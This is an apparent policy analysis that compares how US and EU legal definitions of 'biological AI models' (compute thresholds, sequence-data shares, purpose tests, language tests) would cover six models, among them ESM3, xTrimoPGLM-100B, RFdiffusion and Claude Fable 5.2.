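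Commerce expected its rule on biotechnology software to produce 15 more licence applications a year, costing exporters $230 in total. That estimate covers only the time spent on the forms. A laboratory also has to work out whether the rule covers its software, and the rule can apply when the laboratory shares source code with a foreign researcher inside the United States. Fenwick's *New Controls on Biotech Software May Restrict Exports, Trigger CFIUS Filings* adds that the controls affect how biotechnology companies assess foreign investment. An estimate of the burden of a sequence-data definition should include the time developers spend establishing that they are exempt.

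### Test cases for a drafter

A drafter should write down the result each case ought to have before applying the proposed wording, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterwards. The middle column below assumes a light reporting duty, and a drafter with a different aim may reasonably change it. In the last column, "primarily" means more than half of the tokens processed over the model's whole training history.

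| Test case | Sensible result | Result under the 2023 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protein-only model, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Covered | Covered |
| The same model with slightly more text than protein | Covered | Exempt |
| The same protein data, with text sent through a much smaller part of the model | Covered | Exempt |
| The same DNA and text, with DNA in six-letter instead of one-letter tokens | No change | Can change from covered to exempt |
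| Three protein models for joint use, 6 × 10^22 FLOP each | Covered together | Exempt |
| Language model that calls a small protein design tool | Depends on what the system can do | Usually exempt |
| Small model fine-tuned on data about dangerous viruses | Covered | Usually exempt |
| Splice-site finder trained in four hours | Exempt | Exempt, because of the compute floor |
| Plant-only DNA model, 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Exempt, or a short report | Covered |
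| Protein model whose developer won't disclose its data mix | Covered unless the developer shows otherwise | Undetermined |

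## Other wordings and the models each one catches

A drafter who finds the 2023 wording too easy to get around can measure training data differently, or define models by their purpose or abilities instead. Six models show how much the results differ. The 2023 wording covers xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM3, but not Galactica-120B, Llama-molinst-protein-7b or RFdiffusion. The sixth model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a current frontier language model that is unusually good at predicting protein sequences.

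### A fixed amount of compute spent on sequences

When Epoch AI described the gap for general models trained on a minority of sequences, it suggested that regulators might need to adapt the rule, but it did not propose a new wording. One candidate is to drop the percentage and limit the compute that goes into sequences:

Sequence compute = sequence share × total training compute

Nobody appears to have proposed this rule, so the limit of 10^23 FLOP here is only an illustration. The test covers xTrimoPGLM-100B and excludes Galactica. It also covers the largest ESM3 however an assessor counts its tracks, because the model's sequence compute is between 3.4 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

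Adding text to a protein model's training data doesn't reduce its sequence compute, so a developer can't get under the limit that way. But the share of training compute that must go to sequences to reach the limit shrinks as models grow, from 1% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP to 0.1% at 10^26 and 0.02% at 5 × 10^26. A model that uses 500 billion parameters for each token would reach the limit after about 33 billion amino acids, roughly half of what UniProt held when Meta trained Galactica. A rule meant for biological models would then cover any large chatbot whose developer had added a big protein database to its training data.

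Whether that coverage is needless is debatable, since Fable 5.2 predicts little-studied proteins better than the open protein models do. But a regulator would have to measure very small shares accurately, and would need the developer's records to do so.

The tokenizer also still affects the result, since cutting DNA into six-letter blocks instead of single letters divides the sequence compute by six. A drafter could avoid this by setting the threshold in letters processed instead, say at 500 billion. That would still cover xTrimoPGLM-100B and the largest ESM3. It would also cover a DNA model with 100 million parameters trained on that many letters, which would take one A100 chip about four weeks at 40% of its peak rate.

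### Sequence or structure data

The 2024 *Science* article by Bloomfield and colleagues, several of them at Johns Hopkins University, uses a wider category of data. It recommends that regulation start with models that meet either of two tests:

1. Developers trained the model with very large computational resources, for example more than 10^26 operations, "on very large quantities of biological sequence and/or structure data".
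2. They used less compute, but trained the model on "especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible".

The aim was to evaluate the riskiest models without hampering academic freedom or controlling a large part of AI research. With a definition that names structures, no one has to decide whether a file of coordinates is sequence data. It would also settle whether AlphaFold 3 is covered under a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, regardless of whether its alignments count as sequence data.

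The first test sets no number for "very large quantities," and it is unclear whether the required compute includes all of the model's training or only its training on biological data. A frontier language model whose training data includes a trillion amino acids might pass only if all of its training compute counts.

Under the second test, once someone publishes a sensitive dataset, models trained on it afterwards no longer qualify, because the data has become widely accessible. The article also calls for limits on how researchers share such data, which would make publication less likely, but a drafter should still define sensitivity by what the data contains rather than by who can get it.

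Adding structure data to the wording would still not cover RFdiffusion. The design tool was trained on the right kind of data, but its developers used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the example threshold of 10^26. The first test wouldn't cover xTrimoPGLM-100B or ESM3 at that threshold either. Four months later, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended a threshold of 10^23 for biological models.

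In later testimony to the US House of Representatives, Pannu (2025), from the same centre, described biological AI models more broadly, as those trained on "sequence, structure, function or imaging data". This includes models that learn from microscope images or laboratory measurements, but it sets no minimum amount of data. That is fine for a description, but a law with the same wording could cover a general model because its training data included a few thousand medical scans.

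### Models designed for biology

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), numbered S. 5616, does not mention training data in its definition of a covered model. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have set up an office in the Commerce Department to oversee models that meet three conditions:

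1. Training took more than 10^26 operations.
2. The model is either "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks" or "designed to produce outputs relating to biology", chemistry or one of a few other fields.
3. Users in the United States can access it.

The bill's findings concern the use of advanced AI for weapons and other extreme risks. They don't explain the second half of the second condition, but the sponsors presumably wanted to include specialised models too narrow to count as general-purpose.

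A purpose test makes some hard cases easy, such as GPT-Rosalind, which is plainly designed for biology even though OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained the model on sequences. The bill also settles some questions the 2023 order left open. It applies to any "person", defined as an individual or entity, so a university would count. Its definition of a developer expressly includes someone who fine-tunes a model. A foreign model would qualify if Americans could use it.

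But "relating to biology" is very broad. A school biology tutor and a program that writes vaccine leaflets both produce such outputs. "Designed to" can make the definition too narrow, because it depends on the developer's intent. A company could describe a capable protein model as a general tool for molecular science and dispute the label. The third condition is also awkward, since the definition of a developer includes someone who has only begun a training run, when the model has no outside users.

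The first condition would make the biological wording nearly useless. Even the DNA model Evo 2 would have needed about 44 times as much compute to qualify. With a floor of 10^23, the same wording would cover xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3, and probably Galactica, which Meta built for science. It would still exclude RFdiffusion and Llama-molinst-protein-7b.

The sponsors expected the definition to become outdated, so the bill directed the Secretary of Commerce to recommend any needed changes at least every two years, based on what AI models could contribute to biological, chemical and similar risks.

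### Models that can help with biology

In October 2024, the US AI Safety Institute used the broadest of these wordings in a request for public comment. It defined "chem-bio AI models" as those that "can aid in the analysis, prediction, or generation" of "novel chemical or biological ...". Its examples include protein design tools, viral vector design tools and autonomous experimental platforms.

The institute wanted advice on testing such models and preventing their misuse, and the notice imposed no duties, so a broad definition did little harm. The definition also covers tools that the data-based wordings miss. RFdiffusion, for example, qualifies because it generates new protein structures, whatever data or compute its developers used.

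It is less clear whether a general language model qualifies. Fable 5.2 can identify the domains in a protein from its sequence, so it qualifies under the literal wording. But the institute asked separately about the risks of a large language model using a specialised chem-bio model, which suggests that it considered them different kinds of model.

The Johns Hopkins centre agreed with most of the definition but asked the institute to delete "novel". All current models learn to some degree from existing sequences, structures or functions and generate outputs by sampling from patterns in that data, so it is hard to say when a result is truly new. The centre did not want anyone to have to prove that a design was novel enough.

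This objection is sound. ESM3's fluorescent protein, which differs greatly from any known relative, is surely novel. A natural protein with one changed amino acid might also be novel if no database lists it. The institute's own examples include genome assembly tools, which reconstruct genomes that already exist.

The centre also objected that the definition covers "a broad swath of AI models", not all of which could enable large-scale harm or need safety measures. Deleting "novel" would make it even broader. Epoch AI's database lists 1,196 models in categories that closely match the institute's examples. Universities made most of them, and only 2.5% have a documented risk assessment. A duty to prepare one would therefore apply to more than 1,100 models that have none.

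The centre proposed a narrower group for risk review: biological models whose developers claim "capabilities of concern", such as designing virus variants that evade immunity, models trained on highly sensitive biological data, and models above 10^23 FLOP. Checking developers' claims is easy because nobody has to run the model, but a developer can avoid that test by not making the claim.

Testing would be more reliable, and the centre suggests reusing ProteinGym, a collection of benchmarks that includes 217 sets of laboratory measurements of protein variants. EvolutionaryScale used it to compare versions of ESM3 trained with and without certain viral data. This kind of test suits protein and genome models, but the centre acknowledges it would not work for every biological model.

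### The European language test

The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models" and adds stricter duties, such as risk assessment and incident reporting, for those with "systemic risk". Only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk.

Biological sequences appear only at the second step. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission should consider when it decides whether to designate a model as having systemic risk. As Qureshi and colleagues point out, it gives biological sequences as an example of a specific type of input and output. A model that takes in and produces protein sequences fits that description even if it learned mostly from text, so the share of sequences in its training data doesn't matter here. But the annex only lists factors to consider, and doesn't specify how much weight a protein output should get.

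The first step under the Act is to decide whether a model shows "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, under which a model should normally qualify if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can either "generate language (whether in the form of text or audio)" or turn text into images or video.

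The 10^23 figure matches the US biological threshold but has a different basis. The Commission chose it because it is the typical compute for training a model with 1 billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission chose language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and wrote that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities".

The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, even at 10^24 FLOP, because its tasks are too narrow. They also allow a model that fails the test to qualify if, "exceptionally", it shows enough generality. Their examples include programs that play chess or model the weather, which are excluded if they can do little else, but none of the examples is a biological model.

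### The dispute over ESM3

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the EU should regulate ESM3 but effectively doesn't under the current guidelines. They find some support for coverage in the Act. Recital 98, part of its explanatory preamble, treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Even the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 110 mentions biological risks and lower barriers to weapons development. Recital 99 weighs against coverage because its examples of flexible content are text, audio, images and video.

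They think the guidelines' requirement of language, which they take to mean human language, settles this ambiguity against ESM3. They add that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. That is a little too strong, since a user can prompt it with keywords for a protein's function, but ESM3 still cannot hold a conversation or write a paragraph.

Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests two ways to cover such models without changing the Act. Regulators could treat protein and DNA strings as language, because the guidelines don't require the language to be human. They could also use the exception for models with unusual generality. The argument for applying the exception to ESM3 is that it works across sequence, structure and function, stores a great deal of biological knowledge, and produces outputs that other models can use.

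The first suggestion stretches the wording. The Commission says in a footnote that "text" includes computer code, which helps Hopkins a little because code is not human language either. But the footnote also shows that the Commission spelled out an unusual meaning when it wanted one, and it did not mention proteins.

The exception is more promising. It depends on whether predicting structures, designing sequences and ESM3's other abilities are distinct tasks or parts of one task, protein modelling. The weather example suggests that the Commission would treat protein modelling as a narrow field, however many things a model can do within it.

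Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine:

1. The Commission could read "generality" more broadly, treat ESM3 as general-purpose, and designate it as having systemic risk.
2. It could revise the guidelines by removing the language requirement, adding an exemption from it, or testing for generality within a field such as protein biology.
3. Legislators could amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII whether or not it was general-purpose.
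4. The EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on dual-use goods, which do not currently list biological AI models.

They prefer to combine the first two. Designation would be quick, but the standard is high. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A protein model from 2024 might meet that standard if the Commission compared it with other protein models, but would be very unlikely to if the comparison were with the best general models.

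Removing the language requirement would bring in the largest ESM3, at about 10^24 FLOP. ESM3-open, the small public version that Qureshi and colleagues mainly discuss, is about 37 times below the threshold and would still need the exception for unusual generality.

The third remedy best matches their concern, which is danger rather than generality. A model can be dangerous in one field without having many uses, and Annex XIII already mentions biological sequences. But amending the Act would take a long time. Export controls could restrict transfers out of the EU but would do little about misuse inside it.

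### The case for a narrow European test

The guidelines' approach is reasonable if the Act is mainly about general models. The legislators put "general-purpose" in the name of the class, and a protein model cannot draft a contract or answer a question about history. The Commission also wanted a test that many developers could apply easily, and anyone can tell whether a model writes text.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an expert study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, starts from a similar idea of generality. It proposes scoring models in four areas of ability: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues selected these from 14 abilities identified in research on human and artificial intelligence. ESM3 would probably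 score badly in most of the four areas, but this is only moderate support for the guidelines, because a model that can't process the questions would fail regardless of its capabilities in biology. The study sets no pass mark and does not represent the Commission's position.

The Commission's draft examples included several models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP, but it dropped them because academic and non-profit groups had built them only for research. A test based on generality within a field could affect many university models if it had no compute floor.

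Hopkins replies that the strictest duties would apply only to the most powerful models and that the Act already exempts models developed solely for scientific research. This is a fair answer for the largest ESM3, a commercial product, but less convincing for a university model that companies later adopt, because its developers may not know whether the exemption still applies.

The Commission has used its guidelines to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI since August 2026, but they do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation. Even if ESM3 qualified, its provider would have until August 2027 to comply, because the model was on the market before the rules took effect.

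### The six models under each wording

The first table compares the wordings based on training data. "In" means that the wording covers the model.

| Model | 2023 wording | At least 10^23 FLOP on sequences | Sequence and/or structure data |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | In: all sequences, above 10^23 FLOP | In: 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Out at 10^26 FLOP, in at 10^23 |
| ESM3, largest | In: about 63% sequences, above 10^23 FLOP | In: about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP | Out at 10^26 FLOP, in at 10^23 |
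| Galactica-120B | Out: under 1% sequences | Out: about 2 × 10^21 FLOP | Out: too little biological data |
| Llama-molinst-protein-7b | Out: mostly text, too little compute | Out: roughly 10^19 FLOP at most | Out: too little compute |
| RFdiffusion | Out: structures, too little compute | Out: too little compute in total | Out: right data, too little compute |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Out of the biological clause: sequences almost certainly under half | Unclear: share undisclosed, but 0.1% is enough at 10^26 FLOP | Unclear: amount of biological data undisclosed |

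The second table covers the wordings based on purpose, use and type of output. It does not account for release dates or whether a model is on the EU market.

| Model | Designed for biology (S. 5616) | Can aid biology (AI Safety Institute) | Generates language (EU guidelines) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Out: below 10^26 FLOP | In: generates proteins | Out: no human language |
| ESM3, largest | Out: below 10^26 FLOP | In: predicts and designs proteins | Probably out: no human language, though critics propose an exception |
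| Galactica-120B | Out: below 10^26 FLOP | In: works with protein and chemical strings | In: writes text, above 10^23 FLOP |
| Llama-molinst-protein-7b | Out: below 10^26 FLOP | In: designs proteins on request | Out: writes text, but about 4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| RFdiffusion | Out: below 10^26 FLOP | In: designs protein structures | Out: no language, too little compute |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unclear: general-purpose, but compute undisclosed | In: can analyse proteins | In: writes text, almost certainly above 10^23 FLOP |

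The EU test reverses the 2023 results for the three models between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. It covers Galactica, which learned little from sequences, and leaves out the two protein models. That makes sense for a law about general models, but the test would not suit a drafter who wants to find specialised biological ones.

A fixed limit on the compute spent on sequence data gives the same results as the 2023 wording for the five older models. It closes the dilution loophole but may cover frontier language models whose developers had no particular interest in biology. S. 5616 excludes every biological model in the table, including the two largest, so it avoids burdening biologists.

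The AI Safety Institute's wording is the only one that covers RFdiffusion. It makes no exception for small models, so it also covers the student's splice-site finder and hundreds of similar tools.

### Definitions with two parts

Bloomfield and colleagues and the Johns Hopkins centre both join their tests with "or", so that a small model can qualify for a different reason than a large one. A drafter could combine the fixed limit with a test for sensitive data, covering a model if either of these is true:

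1. Its developers spent more than 10^23 FLOP on biological sequences.
2. They trained it, at any scale, on data in a listed sensitive category.

This would cover a protein model whose training data was diluted with text and a small model fine-tuned on data about dangerous viruses, both of which can escape the 2023 wording. The splice-site finder would stay exempt, and so would RFdiffusion, unless the rule added a test of what models can do. The large plant-only DNA model would remain covered under the first part, but a regulator could ask its developer for only a short notice and reserve safety testing for models that meet the second part.

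The second part depends on a good list. Experts would have to update it as laboratories produced new kinds of measurements. A very detailed list could also help someone looking for dangerous data. A regulator would have to rely largely on what developers disclosed without reliable tools for detecting such data in a training set.

Joining two tests with "and" narrows a definition. Adding a floor of 10^23 FLOP to the institute's wording would exempt nearly all academic tools but still cover xTrimoPGLM-100B, the largest ESM3, Galactica and almost certainly Fable 5.2. Nobody would have to measure what share of a model's training data is biological sequences. The combined definition would also cover many ordinary chatbots, because most large language models can give some help with analysing a protein. A regulator who wants to test biological skill wherever it appears might accept that, but one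 who wants a short list of specialised models would still need a test based on their data or purpose.
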